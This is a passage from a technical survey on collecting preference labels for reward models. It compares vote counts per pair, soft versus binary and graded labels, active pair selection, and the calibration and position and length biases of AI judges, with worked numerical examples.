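In the logistic model of Cheng and colleagues, the two plans perform about equally well. The learned direction determines the order. When the model is correct and training uses every vote, the variance of that direction is proportional to 1/(nm) for $n$ items with $m$ votes each, so it depends only on the total number of votes, provided that there are many items.

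Rounding to the majority label wastes some of those votes. The variance then falls only as $1/(n\sqrt{m})$, so apart from constant factors, ten votes reduce it about as much as three would without rounding. On easy items the majority is almost certain in advance, so the label adds little. Only items whose score is within about $1/\sqrt{m}$ of a tie remain informative, and they make up about $1/\sqrt{m}$ of the data. The loss is smaller when most items are close to a tie and larger when most are easy. For a developer who already has several votes per pair, this loss is a strong argument for keeping the vote shares, at least when the model is right.

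Real pairs also differ in ways that a reward model does not capture, and this favours spreading the votes out. Suppose the developer wants to know how often people prefer concise answers to wordy ones. The true probability averages 0.6 but varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 0.1. With $n$ pairs and $m$ votes on each, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(0.01 + \frac{0.23}{m}\right),$$

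where 0.01 is the variance between pairs and 0.23 is the average variance of a vote. A thousand votes on a thousand pairs give 0.00024. A thousand votes on a hundred pairs give 0.00033, so the second plan would need 1,375 votes to match the first.

The best number of votes per pair, $m$, increases with the cost of preparing a pair. If preparing a pair costs $c$ times as much as collecting a vote, the variance for a fixed budget is lowest at $m = \sqrt{0.23c/0.01}$, or about $4.8\sqrt{c}$. When the two cost the same, about five votes per pair is best, which reduces the variance by 30% compared with one vote per pair. When new pairs are nearly free, one vote each is best.

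### Evidence from crowdsourcing and preference data

Researchers who pay crowds of workers to label images have studied this choice for years. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, analysed a method that estimates each worker's reliability by comparing the worker's answers with the model's predictions. For a fixed number $N$ of labels and $r$ labels per item, their bound on the error is proportional to

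$$\frac{\sqrt{r}}{(1-2\beta)\sqrt{N}},$$

where β measures the doubt that remains about an item's true label. More labels per item reduce β but increase $\sqrt{r}$, because they leave fewer items. The bound favours one label per item when workers are right at least 82.5% of the time.

The evidence for single labels was even stronger in the experiments. In one test on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, a fifth of the simulated workers were always right and the rest guessed, so only 28% of labels were correct. The new method still did best with one label per image, while a standard method for estimating reliability improved as the number of labels per image rose from one to five. One label per image was also best for the new method on real annotations from the image dataset MS-COCO, with a fixed budget of 35,000 annotations.

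Khetan and colleagues also found that when each image had several labels, training on the vote shares did significantly better than training on the majority label. Their own method also trains on probabilities, which it can compute from a single label given the worker's reliability, so soft labels can be used even with one vote per item.

Preference data may fall on either side of the 82.5% threshold. If every pair were equally hard, workers at the threshold would agree with each other 71% of the time. *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data, reports nearly 80% agreement among human annotators, who could also answer "tie". Older preference datasets, where disagreement limits accuracy to 60–70%, are probably below the threshold. The analogy with image labeling is also imperfect, because Khetan and colleagues assume that each image has one true label and that a worker is equally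 reliable on all images in a class. When people split 60–40 between two responses, the 40% may not be mistaken.

Recent preference studies offer evidence on data quality and quantity, but none isolates the effect of repeated votes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a small starting set hardly improved a reward model. Training on 290,000 curated pairs produced an 8-billion-parameter model that beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Curation changes both which pairs the model sees and how accurate their labels are, so either could explain the gain. Annotation cost $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. At the same price per vote, labeling 290,000 pairs would cost $29,000 to $203,000 with one vote each, or $290,000 to about $2 million with ten.

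*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends putting more effort into each comparison when human labels are scarce, by using the best of a larger set of candidates, and collecting more comparisons when AI judges make labels cheap. For the first case, it assumes that people can easily find the best candidate. Finding it with a knockout tournament takes $N - 1$ comparisons, or seven for eight candidates. The paper gives the figure as $\log_2 N$, which is the number of rounds. A developer who pays for each comparison might do better to use all seven as training data.

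Another way to reduce the number of votes is to get more information from each one. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses response times as a signal of preference strength, since people tend to answer faster when their preference is stronger. In tests with simulated preferences and response times, the method needed 61–83% as much data as an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to perform equally well. A control with shuffled times confirmed that the gain came from the information in the times. Unlike a panel average, this signal reduces the number of votes as well as the number of pairs. Real response times also depend on the annotator's speed and the length of the text, so the method compares times only within groups, such as one annotator's answers.

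### Choosing which pairs to label

Giving every pair the same number of votes wastes some on easy pairs, since three votes settle a 90–10 pair but a 60–40 pair needs 67. *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling* (2014) treats the share of workers who would answer "yes" to an item as a hidden soft label, and chooses the item for each new vote based on the votes so far. If one pair has three votes to none and another has one vote each way, one more vote can change the majority only on the second pair.

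Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, extend the idea to reward models, where a vote on one pair also provides information about others. They aim to order every pair correctly with as few votes as possible. Many earlier methods collect the next vote on the pair with the most uncertain reward gap. Zhao and Jun instead subtract the size of the estimated gap from its uncertainty and choose the pair with the largest result. Suppose the estimated gap is 2.0 ± 1.5 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.5 for another. The first gap is more uncertain, but its whole range is positive, so the order is already clear. Under the new rule, the next vote goes to the second pair, because its range includes zero.

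The saving can be large. Suppose 99 of 100 unrelated pairs have a reward gap of 1 and the other has a gap of 0.1. By the normal approximation, a 95% chance of ordering a pair correctly takes about 10 votes for each easy pair and 1,080 for the close one. Giving every pair 1,080 votes would take 108,000 in total, while stopping on each easy pair once its order is clear would take about 2,070. For $d$ unrelated pairs, all but one with a large gap and the last with a small gap $\varepsilon$, Zhao and Jun prove that the total grows as $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$ under their rule and as $d/\varepsilon^2$ under a rule based on uncertainty alone, ignoring logarithmic factors.

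They also tested the rule on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers. They kept a small language model fixed and trained only the layer that outputs the score, adding 50 labels at a time. Over 50 runs, the rule consistently gave higher accuracy on held-out pairs than random selection and four other methods. Because each pair in the dataset has one fixed label, the experiment tested which pairs to label but could not test whether close pairs should be labeled more than once.

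Other studies also support labelling close pairs when the budget is small. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that labelling pairs with small predicted reward gaps worked better, as did spending more of the budget in early rounds of training. A synthetic judge supplied the labels, and the study assumed that every pair cost the same to label. People may take longer over close pairs, and the annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* took from ten seconds to five minutes per pair. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that choosing pairs for their expected information worked best on a tight budget, while a different method gave better and more stable results when votes were almost unlimited.

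Closeness alone is a poor basis for choosing which pairs to compare. Zhao and Jun simulated 60 easy pairs and 40 close ones, with the close pairs all differing in nearly the same way. A method that always chose the pair with the smallest estimated gap used most of its votes on the close pairs, so it gathered little information about the other differences between outputs. It did much worse than every other method, including random selection.

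A truly close pair is informative, just as a tie is, though it takes many votes or a good soft label to establish how close it is. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) seems to show the opposite. When its simulations gave more training pairs a preference probability between 0.4 and 0.6, the learned reward became less accurate and varied more between runs. The paper takes this as support for training on clear preferences. However, the simulations chose pairs at random and replaced their true probabilities, so a pair with a large reward gap could get labels that were almost coin flips. The simulations therefore tested the effect of corrupted labels rather than the effect of truly close pairs.

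## When do binary labels recover the ranking better?

*When Less Is More* (Xu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) proves that binary labels can produce a better ranking than graded answers such as "much better" or "slightly better", even though graded answers give more detail. In the paper's model, a developer who keeps only the winner of each comparison needs fewer comparisons to recover the true order. The result depends on an assumption about how people choose grades.

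### Counting wins and counting grades

Suppose an annotator answers with a whole number from −K to K, excluding zero. A positive answer favours A, a negative one favours B, and the size gives the strength. With K = 2, an answer of +1 means that A is slightly better and −2 means that B is much better. Write γ for the true reward gap. Xu and colleagues assume that the probability of answer $k$ is

$$P(Y=k) \propto \exp\bigl(\phi(\operatorname{sign}(k)\,\gamma) + \psi(|k|)\bigr).$$

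The function φ increases with the gap and satisfies φ(−γ) = −φ(γ), so the better output is more likely to win. The function ψ controls how common each strength is. If φ(γ) = γ/2, A wins with the Bradley–Terry probability σ(γ).

Xu and colleagues rank the outputs with the counting algorithm, which adds up the answers in an output's favour, subtracts the answers against it, and sorts the outputs by total. The graded version uses each answer's full numerical value, and the binary version replaces it with +1 or −1.

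The better version is the one with the higher signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is the squared mean of a single answer divided by its variance. If A wins with probability $p$, and $t = 2p - 1$, the two ratios are

$$\text{SNR}_{\text{binary}} = \frac{t^2}{1-t^2}, \qquad \text{SNR}_{\text{graded}} = \frac{t^2}{1-t^2+1/S},$$

where $S$ is the signal-to-noise ratio of the strength alone, ignoring which output won. Whenever annotators use more than one strength, 1/S is positive and the graded ratio is lower. By the normal approximation, a 95% chance of the right order takes about 2.71/SNR comparisons.

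Xu and colleagues also prove that the chance of a wrong order falls exponentially as comparisons accumulate, with a faster exponential rate for binary answers. The ratio of the binary error to the graded error therefore tends to zero. The same holds for the average share of misordered pairs in a longer list.

In practice, the difference can be small. Suppose A wins 60% of the time and 30% of answers are strong, whichever side wins. After 100 comparisons, the binary count gives the wrong order about 2.1% of the time and the graded count about 2.7%. After 1,000 comparisons, the binary error rate is about a tenth of the graded error rate, but both are about one in a billion or less.

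Graded labels can need more comparisons when they have more levels of strength. For a close pair, the graded count needs about $1 + 1/S$ times as many comparisons as the binary count. Xu and colleagues prove that $S$ is at least 8 with two levels, so the graded count needs at most 12.5% more comparisons. With five levels, and stronger answers never more common than weaker ones, $S$ can fall to 1.78, and the graded count can need 56% more.

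Xu and colleagues' simulations agree with the theory. In one set, they ranked 40 items using four levels of strength and 50 to 500 comparisons per pair, and the binary count misordered fewer pairs in every setting. With only two items, the graded count did better when there were few comparisons. This is at least partly because the binary count, a sum of +1s and −1s, ties more often, and they treat a tie as a failure.

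### Why the grades are noise in this model

The result follows from one feature of the formula. Among the comparisons that A wins, the probability of strength $k$ is

$$P(Y=k \mid Y>0) = \frac{e^{\phi(\gamma)+\psi(k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\phi(\gamma)+\psi(j)}} = \frac{e^{\psi(k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\psi(j)}}.$$

The gap γ cancels, and the same calculation for B's wins gives the same probabilities. In this model, annotators answer "much better" as often on a near tie as on an obvious pair, and equally often whether they choose the better or the worse output. The graded count therefore multiplies each vote by a random number unrelated to the outputs, so dropping that number must help recover the ranking. The simulations drew their answers from the same model, so they confirm the algebra but cannot test whether real annotators answer this way.

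The counting algorithm is also part of the problem. Fitting the full model to the graded answers would give the same estimate of γ as fitting it to the binary answers, because the model would not use the strengths. Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern for repeated votes, where fuller information speeds up learning only if the method can represent how people label.

The result is also consistent with Liu and colleagues' theorem that finer labels do no harm, because that theorem assumes labels that average to the true probability. If "slightly better" stood for 0.75 and "much better" for 1, the labels in the 60% example would average 0.565. The two papers also use different binary labels. Liu and colleagues treat a binary vote as a graded label with extra noise, so an annotator who leans towards A sometimes votes for B, whereas in Xu and colleagues' setup the vote always goes to the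 response the annotator called better.

### What informative grades are worth

Now suppose that strong answers favour the better output. A still wins 60% of the time, but strong wins make up 30% of answers, weak wins 30%, weak losses 30% and strong losses 10%. If a weak answer scores 1 and a strong answer scores 2, the mean answer is

$$2(0.3) + 0.3 - 0.3 - 2(0.1) = 0.4.$$

The mean square is 4(0.4) + 0.6 = 2.2, so the variance is 2.2 − 0.16 = 2.04. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore 0.16/2.04 = 0.078. When the grades are pure noise, the mean is 0.26, the variance is 1.83 and the ratio is 0.037. The table compares these cases with binary answers and with a cut-off model described below.

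| Answers | Strong wins | Weak wins | Weak losses | Strong losses | Signal-to-noise ratio | Comparisons for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | – | – | – | – | 0.042 | 65 |
| Graded, strength unrelated to the gap | 18% | 42% | 28% | 12% | 0.037 | 74 |
| Graded, cut-off model | 20% | 40% | 30% | 10% | 0.050 | 55 |
| Graded, very informative strength | 30% | 30% | 30% | 10% | 0.078 | 35 |

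Grades can be worth keeping even if they are only slightly informative. If 30% of answers are strong, the graded count matches the binary count once 63% of strong answers and 59% of weak answers favor the better output.

The gain in the last row is probably too large, because a standard account of how people choose predicts a smaller one. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) shows that the Bradley–Terry model follows if each annotator perceives the true gap plus a random error with a logistic distribution, and chooses A when the perceived gap is positive. The same annotator would naturally answer "much better" when the perceived gap is large.

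*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) describes a model of this kind, in which fixed cut-offs divide the perceived gap into grades. The third row of the table uses logistic errors and the cut-off that makes 30% of answers strong. The graded count then needs 55 comparisons instead of 65. Xu and colleagues' model can give exactly the same winning probabilities, so we cannot tell from data on winners alone which account of the grades is right.

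A finer scale can reduce the number of labels needed by more. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026) gives a classic benchmark: splitting a normally distributed measure into two halves loses about 36% of the explained variance, so a study needs a sample about 1.57 times as large. The same factor applies to close pairs if annotators report the gap they perceive exactly and the errors in that perceived gap are normally distributed. Discarding excellent grades can therefore increase the number of labels needed about as much as keeping useless grades on a five-level scale.

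*Covariate-dependent Joint Modeling of Multivariate Ordinal Preferences* (2026) proves that, under another model, reducing a person's ratings of several items to a ranking always lowers the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the data determine the model's parameters. But some of those parameters describe how people use the rating scale, so the result does not show that the learned order is less accurate.

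### Do real grades follow the gap?

Xu and colleagues base their model on three datasets: NBA scores from the 2023–24 season, MovieLens film ratings, and GPT-4's ratings of answers from several language models. In all three, large differences are rarer than small ones. But the figures pool all the pairs, so they don't test whether strength is unrelated to the gap. Strong answers are also the minority in the cut-off model, where strength does depend on the gap.

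Their test on MovieLens compares the two counts. For every pair of films with at least 200 ratings each, they took the users who gave the two films different ratings and put 70% of these comparisons in a training set. One method added up the rating differences, and the other counted how many users rated each film higher. Each method then predicted the preferences in the remaining 30%. Over 100 random splits, the binary count was more accurate, with a t-statistic of 18.6. With many film pairs, even a small gain in accuracy can produce a large t-statistic, because the statistic also grows with sample size.

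The scoring also favours the binary count. Suppose 60% of users rate film A one star above film B, and 40% rate B two stars above A. The binary count ranks A higher, while the graded count ranks B higher by an average of 0.2 stars. The test checks only which film each remaining user rated higher, so predicting A is right 60% of the time and predicting B 40%. The graded count would lose this test even with unlimited data and no noise, because it also includes how much higher each user rated one film than the other. A developer has to decide whether a majority with mild preferences should outweigh a minority with strong ones.

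Xu and colleagues found that the binary count tended to do better on film pairs with more comparisons, and they take this as support for their theorem. The pattern could also come from the scoring, which favors agreement with the majority preference, because more comparisons bring the binary count closer to that preference.

In two sports studies that *Introducing Powerwise (PWR)* (2025) cites, however, methods that used score differences tended to predict better than methods that used only wins and losses. One of the studies included NBA seasons, the same kind of data that Xu and colleagues use to motivate their model. Powerwise, a rating method for college lacrosse, treats any margin above seven goals as seven, to discourage teams from running up the score. Such a cap also limits how much one extreme result can affect the ranking, without discarding all the information in the margins.

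For language models, the most direct evidence comes from Khorasani and colleagues' analysis of HelpSteer3, an Nvidia dataset that rates the strength of each preference on three levels. They set aside one annotator's answer at a time, kept the pairs on which all the other annotators agreed about the winner, and checked whether the remaining annotator agreed too. The remaining annotator agreed 96.4% of the time when the others' average strength was between 1 and 1.5, and 100% of the time when it was higher (3,929 votes).

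If strength were unrelated to the gap, it should not predict agreement in this way. But the test covers only pairs on which the other annotators were unanimous. Perfect agreement over so many human votes is unusual, so the released data may already exclude the pairs that divided annotators most. Khorasani and colleagues add that they cannot distinguish a larger reward gap from less noise in the judgments.

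A smaller study in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge 75 pairs of answers again after three days, to check whether they would repeat their choices. They chose the same side for 34 of the 46 pairs where they had first called one answer "much better" (74%), and for 17 of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better" (59%). As expected, they repeated the stronger preferences more often, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −7 to +37 percentage points, which includes zero, even without allowing for repeated answers from the same person.

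Grades can follow the gap from pair to pair without helping to order any single pair. If annotators answered "much better" more often on easy pairs, but their wrong answers on each pair were as strong as their right ones, counting wins would still be the best way to order each pair. The grades would still help to order outputs that nobody compared, as vote shares do. The HelpSteer3 result supports this use of grades more clearly than it supports giving strong answers extra weight within a pair. Testing whether that extra weight helps would require many graded answers to the same pair, to see whether the minority answers are weaker.

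Stated strength may also measure the gap poorly even when it contains some information. On MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations per pair, Kaufmann and colleagues found that using stated strength raised a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Using agreement between annotators raised it by 3.0 points.

### If only the order matters

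Another argument for hard labels draws on Sun and colleagues' claim that developers need only a score that ranks outputs correctly, not accurate preference probabilities. They call this requirement order consistency, meaning that an output with a higher true reward should also have a higher learned score. Any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward meets this requirement. Order consistency is enough for best-of-N sampling, but not for reinforcement learning with a penalty.

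This argument applies to the finished model. A developer who cares only about how the model ranks outputs may still want probabilities in the training data, because the strength of a preference helps the model rank outputs that nobody compared.

Sun and colleagues assume that annotators are more likely to choose the better output when the gap in quality is wider. Under this assumption, they prove that a reward model that agrees with nearly all the labels must also put most pairs in the right order. The guarantee requires agreement with more than 85% of labels, which no reward model can reach on older preference datasets because annotators disagree too often. Even agreement with 99.5% of labels guarantees the right order on at most about 72% of pairs.

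If only the order matters, developers can also replace the Bradley–Terry loss. Sun and colleagues propose splitting each comparison into two examples, a winner and a loser. They train an ordinary classifier to predict whether an output won from that output alone, and use the predicted log-odds of winning as the reward. This method discards more information than a hard label does, because losing to an excellent output counts the same as losing to a poor one. It can still recover the order because better outputs win more often against typical opponents. It also works with standard tools such as gradient-boosted decision trees.

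In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) tested both approaches in more than 12,000 runs, covering six language models and two datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. Existing reward models served as the annotators and supplied the true rewards. For each test prompt, the newly trained reward model selected the best of 500 answers, and the true reward of that answer measured the model's performance.

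With 40,000 labels and error rates from 5% to 38%, the Bradley–Terry model did better than the classifiers when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but the classifiers' performance fell less as the error rate rose. In a separate test with a fixed noise setting and 5,000 to 40,000 labels, the classifiers consistently did better and improved more steadily with more labels.

The simulated annotators made mistakes exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, with a probability that was a logistic function of the reward gap, so the classifiers' advantage did not come from a violation of that assumption. The experiments show that a reward model can select good answers without a loss designed to fit preference probabilities. They did not include soft labels, so they do not show whether training on probabilities would have improved either method. The Bradley–Terry model did better than the classifiers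 on clean labels, and averaging several votes makes labels less noisy, which is a reason to expect some benefit from soft labels.

Comparing answers to different prompts also gave better results than comparing two answers to the same prompt, especially when the two answers were of similar quality, which makes a single hard label close to random.

Collecting more hard labels can compensate for their noise. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained reward models of several sizes on 300,000 comparisons, with 33.6% of the labels reversed by noise. The results followed the same trend as with clean labels, although the fit was slightly looser. The paper's theory predicts this trend for noisy labels only when there are more comparisons, so that the errors can average out.

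## Where do the probabilities come from, and what happens when they are wrong?

A soft label improves on a single vote only if it is close to the true preference probability. Developers get soft labels from panels of annotators, graded answers, language models acting as judges, and the scores of existing reward models. Labels from all of these sources contain errors, and a bias shared by many labels does more harm than random errors, which tend to average out.

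### Vote shares among annotators

A panel's vote share is an unbiased estimate of the true preference probability $p$ if the annotators are a random sample of the people the language model should serve. Its typical error with $m$ votes is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$. When $p$ is 0.6, this error is 0.24 for four votes and 0.15 for ten.

Public datasets have few annotators per pair. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) lists averages of 3.5 in HelpSteer2, four in MultiPref and 7.6 in a set of Reddit summaries. Such small groups make people look more united than they are. If three annotators choose at random, the majority gets 75% of the votes on average, and with four annotators it gets 69%. The average majority of 74% in HelpSteer2 is therefore weak evidence of agreement.

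Random error can easily reverse the order of two labels. Suppose people prefer A to B with probability 0.6 and A to C with probability 0.7, so B should rank above C. If ten annotators vote on each pair, the vote shares are in the wrong order about 24% of the time and equal about 17% of the time. More votes or more pairs reduce this error, but not the error that arises when the annotators' tastes differ from the users'.

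Small panels also make a good model look worse than it is. Halpern and colleagues prove that even a perfect model shows some error when developers compare its predictions with vote shares. On the 60–40 pair, using only four votes adds 0.06 to the model's average squared error.

### Graded answers

A developer who collects graded answers has to assign a probability to each grade. On a five-level scale, the obvious values are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, but annotators may not have those probabilities in mind when they choose a grade. Liu and colleagues' guideline addresses this by defining "slightly better" as preferred by 75% of the population, but annotators then have to predict other people's choices as well as form their own opinion.

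If annotators could do this well, one answer would be as informative as many votes. When the true probability is 0.6, an annotator might answer "same" 60% of the time and "slightly better" 40% of the time. These answers average 0.6 with a typical error of 0.12, so each is as precise as 16 votes. But annotators who answer "better" 60% of the time and "worse" 40% of the time are also unbiased, and each of their answers is only as precise as one vote.

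Annotators who report their own opinions instead often introduce a bias. Suppose a pair divides people 60–40 and everyone has a mild preference. The average label is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.55. If the majority answers "better" and the minority answers "slightly worse", the average rises to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.70, even though the vote split is the same. Liu and colleagues took the labels in their experiments from a reward model, so they did not test whether people can make the forecasts the guideline requires.

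### AI judges, from Constitutional AI to RLAIF

*Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, used an AI judge to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. The assistant wrote two responses to each of 182,831 prompts, which were all meant to provoke harmful answers and were mostly written by a language model. The judge then saw the conversation, the responses marked (A) and (B), and one of 16 principles, chosen at random. Under one principle, the judge had to choose the less harmful response, the one a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would give.

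The label came from the judge's probabilities for the two answers, rescaled to add up to 1. If the judge gave (A) 0.3 and (B) 0.2, for example, the label for (A) would be 0.6. *Constitutional AI* reports that these soft labels gave "much better results" than hard labels, and suggests that this was because they were fairly well calibrated. The paper gives no figures for this comparison, which rests on a qualitative impression of the finished assistant's responses, not on a measurement of the reward model's ranking.

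The researchers also had the judge reason step by step before answering. The judge usually stated which response was better in its reasoning, so the probability it then gave was close to 0% or 100%. Limiting these probabilities to between 20% and 80% improved the results slightly, and limiting them to between 40% and 60% improved them further. Without a limit, the trained assistants gave more extreme responses.

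With the narrower limit, almost every label becomes 0.6 or 0.4, which is nearly the same as label smoothing with ε = 0.4. The improvement is therefore evidence that overconfident labels do harm, but not that giving each pair its own probability helps.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to summaries and helpful dialogue. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The researchers asked Google's PaLM 2 models, acting as judges, which of two responses was better, and took the label from the judge's probabilities for the answers "1" and "2". They then swapped the two responses, asked again and averaged the results.

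They did this because the judges had a position bias, a tendency to favour an output because of its place in the prompt. On summaries, the largest model chose the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs, the mid-sized one for 21% and the smallest for 56%. In these cases, the largest model nearly always chose the first position and the other two the second.

Averaging the two probabilities corrects only part of this bias. Suppose the true probability for A is 0.6, and the judge adds 2 to the log-odds of whichever output comes first. The judge then gives A a probability of 0.92 when A comes first and 0.17 when it comes second. The average, 0.54, is on the correct side of 0.5 but too close to it. With a position bias of 3, even a true probability of 0.7 averages 0.54, so preferences of different strength can end up with the same label. Averaging the log-odds instead would recover the true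 value in both cases, if the bias is the same size in both orders.

The largest judge chose the same summary as the human annotator 78% of the time. Lee and colleagues compare this with an agreement rate of 73–77% between people. But they tested the judge only on pairs where the human annotator had been highly confident, and people probably agree more often on those pairs too. They also scored only which summary the judge preferred, so the 78% does not measure whether its probabilities were accurate.

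### How well calibrated are AI judges?

Later work has found that AI judges usually give probabilities that are too extreme. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that judges' confidence significantly overstates how often they are right.

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) measured this for four open language models from 2024 with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It used expected calibration error, which groups judgments by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. The table shows the results for the smallest and largest models on human votes from Chatbot Arena. The last column gives the chance that a correct judgment has higher confidence than an incorrect one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

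| Judge | Source of the confidence | Expected calibration error | Chance that a correct judgment has higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Answer probability, one order | 0.218 | 0.709 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Answer probability, average of both orders | 0.138 | 0.711 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Confidence written as a number | 0.129 | 0.477 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Answer probability, one order | 0.138 | 0.735 |
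| Llama 3.1 70B | Answer probability, average of both orders | 0.112 | 0.736 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Confidence written as a number | 0.073 | 0.472 |

Averaging over both orders reduced calibration error for all four models on all three of the paper's main benchmarks. Written confidence had the lowest error in this table, but it did not separate correct judgments from incorrect ones. A judge that always wrote its average accuracy would be perfectly calibrated, but its written confidence would give no information about preference strength.

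Written numbers were more useful when the prompt asked directly for the probability that A is better. In a test on 490 pairs, *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) grouped the pairs by predicted probability and compared each group's average prediction with how often A won. The average difference was 0.12 for written probabilities and 0.27 for answer probabilities. In the group where the answer probabilities averaged 0.98, A won only 61% of the time.

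The answer probabilities also put some groups in the wrong order. A won 57% of the time in a group where the probabilities averaged 0.31, but only 36% of the time in a group where they averaged 0.69. A correction that only stretches or shrinks the probabilities cannot fix this order. Some groups may contain few pairs, though, and the average across groups gives each the same weight.

Using all of the judge's probabilities is still usually better than using only its top answer. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that averaging over the possible answers was more accurate than taking the most likely one in 92 of 120 cases. With averaging, judges did better without step-by-step reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. This is consistent with *Constitutional AI*, where reasoning pushed the probabilities to the extremes. Lee and colleagues found that reasoning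 generally improved agreement with people, but they measured only whether the judge picked the same winner.

In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of correcting a judge. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash vote ten times on each pair, with a random persona each time, and used the share of votes for each response as the target. The results therefore measure agreement with simulated people. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) and how often the judge agreed with the majority vote.

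| Method | Gemma 2 9B: typical error | Gemma 2 9B: agreement | Qwen2.5 7B: typical error | Qwen2.5 7B: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probabilities, uncorrected | 0.34 | 81% | 0.42 | 74% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.29 | 81% | 0.34 | 74% |
| Training on single votes | 0.28 | 87% | 0.30 | 86% |

Temperature scaling makes the judge less overconfident by dividing every log-odds by the same number, which developers choose using labelled pairs. This never moves a probability across 0.5, so the output with the higher probability in each pair stays the same.

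The last method trains the judge itself. The judge outputs a probability $p$ and receives a reward of $1-(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is a single vote recorded as 0 or 1. If 60% of voters prefer an output, the judge earns the highest average reward by answering 0.6, so it can learn probabilities without seeing vote shares. Training on 50,000 single votes worked better than training on 5,000 vote shares, each computed from ten votes. But the judges trained on vote shares learned by imitating written answers instead, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of spreading votes over more pairs.

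A biased judge can still be useful if its bias is predictable. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that combining a whole panel of judges and correcting the result with labelled examples usually gave better probabilities than first dropping the less accurate judges.

### Score gaps from an existing reward model

An existing reward model can label a pair with $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, the Bradley–Terry probability for the gap between its two scores. This takes little compute, and the labels are always consistent with a single ranking because the model gives each output one score. But they also repeat every mistake in that ranking. The sizes of the gaps may be wrong too. *Constitutional AI* notes that reward model scores become less calibrated at higher values.

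Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured the calibration of reward models on the five domains of RewardBench 2 that have one correct answer among four. They used the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two outputs, to convert the four scores into each answer's probability of being the best. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but some models did well on only one of the two measures.

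The link was strongest for safety and focus, and weakest for mathematics and precise instruction following. Thies and colleagues suggest that one small slip can ruin an answer in the last two domains, so a model's confidence is a weaker sign of whether the answer is correct.

The calibration measurement may be wrong, because the paper's formula divides each raw score by the sum of the four scores, whereas a Bradley–Terry reward model requires exponentials of the scores. If the code follows the printed formula, adding a constant to every score would change the measured calibration but not the model's predictions. The benchmark also has known correct answers, so it tests whether score gaps match the chance of being correct rather than how people divide on contested pairs.

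### How a wrong probability changes the order

In the earlier example, people prefer A to B with probability 0.6 and A to C with probability 0.7. Suppose A and C are equally long, B is shorter, and the judge has a length bias that doubles the odds of it preferring the longer output. The table compares this bias with two other distortions.

| Labels | A over B | A over C | Gap between A and B | Gap between A and C | Learned order of B and C |
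|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.85 | B above C |
| Length bias | 0.75 | 0.70 | 1.10 | 0.85 | C above B |
| Uniform overconfidence (all gaps doubled) | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.69 | B above C |
| Labels limited to 40–60% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.41 | Tied |

The length bias reverses the ranking of B and C even though both labels still favor the right response in each pair. A developer who checked only how often the judge agrees with the majority on these pairs would find no error.

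The biased labels also look consistent with each other. Doubling the odds of the longer output is the same as adding 0.69 to its score, so the labels fit a Bradley–Terry model perfectly. The judge would show the same bias if it compared B and C directly, giving B a probability of 0.44 when people prefer it with probability 0.61. More labels from the same judge would therefore reinforce the mistake. To find it, a developer needs human votes on pairs where the shorter output is often the better one.

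Length effects nearly this large occur in practice, including among people. In Lee and colleagues' study, human evaluators preferred the RLAIF model's summaries to the baseline's 71% of the time. The RLAIF summaries were about 24% longer, and adjusting for length reduced the figure to 59%, which lowers the odds by a factor of 1.7. Some of the length effect may be a reasonable preference for summaries that contain more information.

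Hard labels only partly solve the problem. Rounding both labels to 1 removes the false difference but leaves B and C tied. If the hard labels are instead sampled from the judge's probabilities, the reward model learns the same wrong order, given enough samples.

Uniform overconfidence does much less damage. It stretches every gap but keeps the order, and temperature scaling can undo it.

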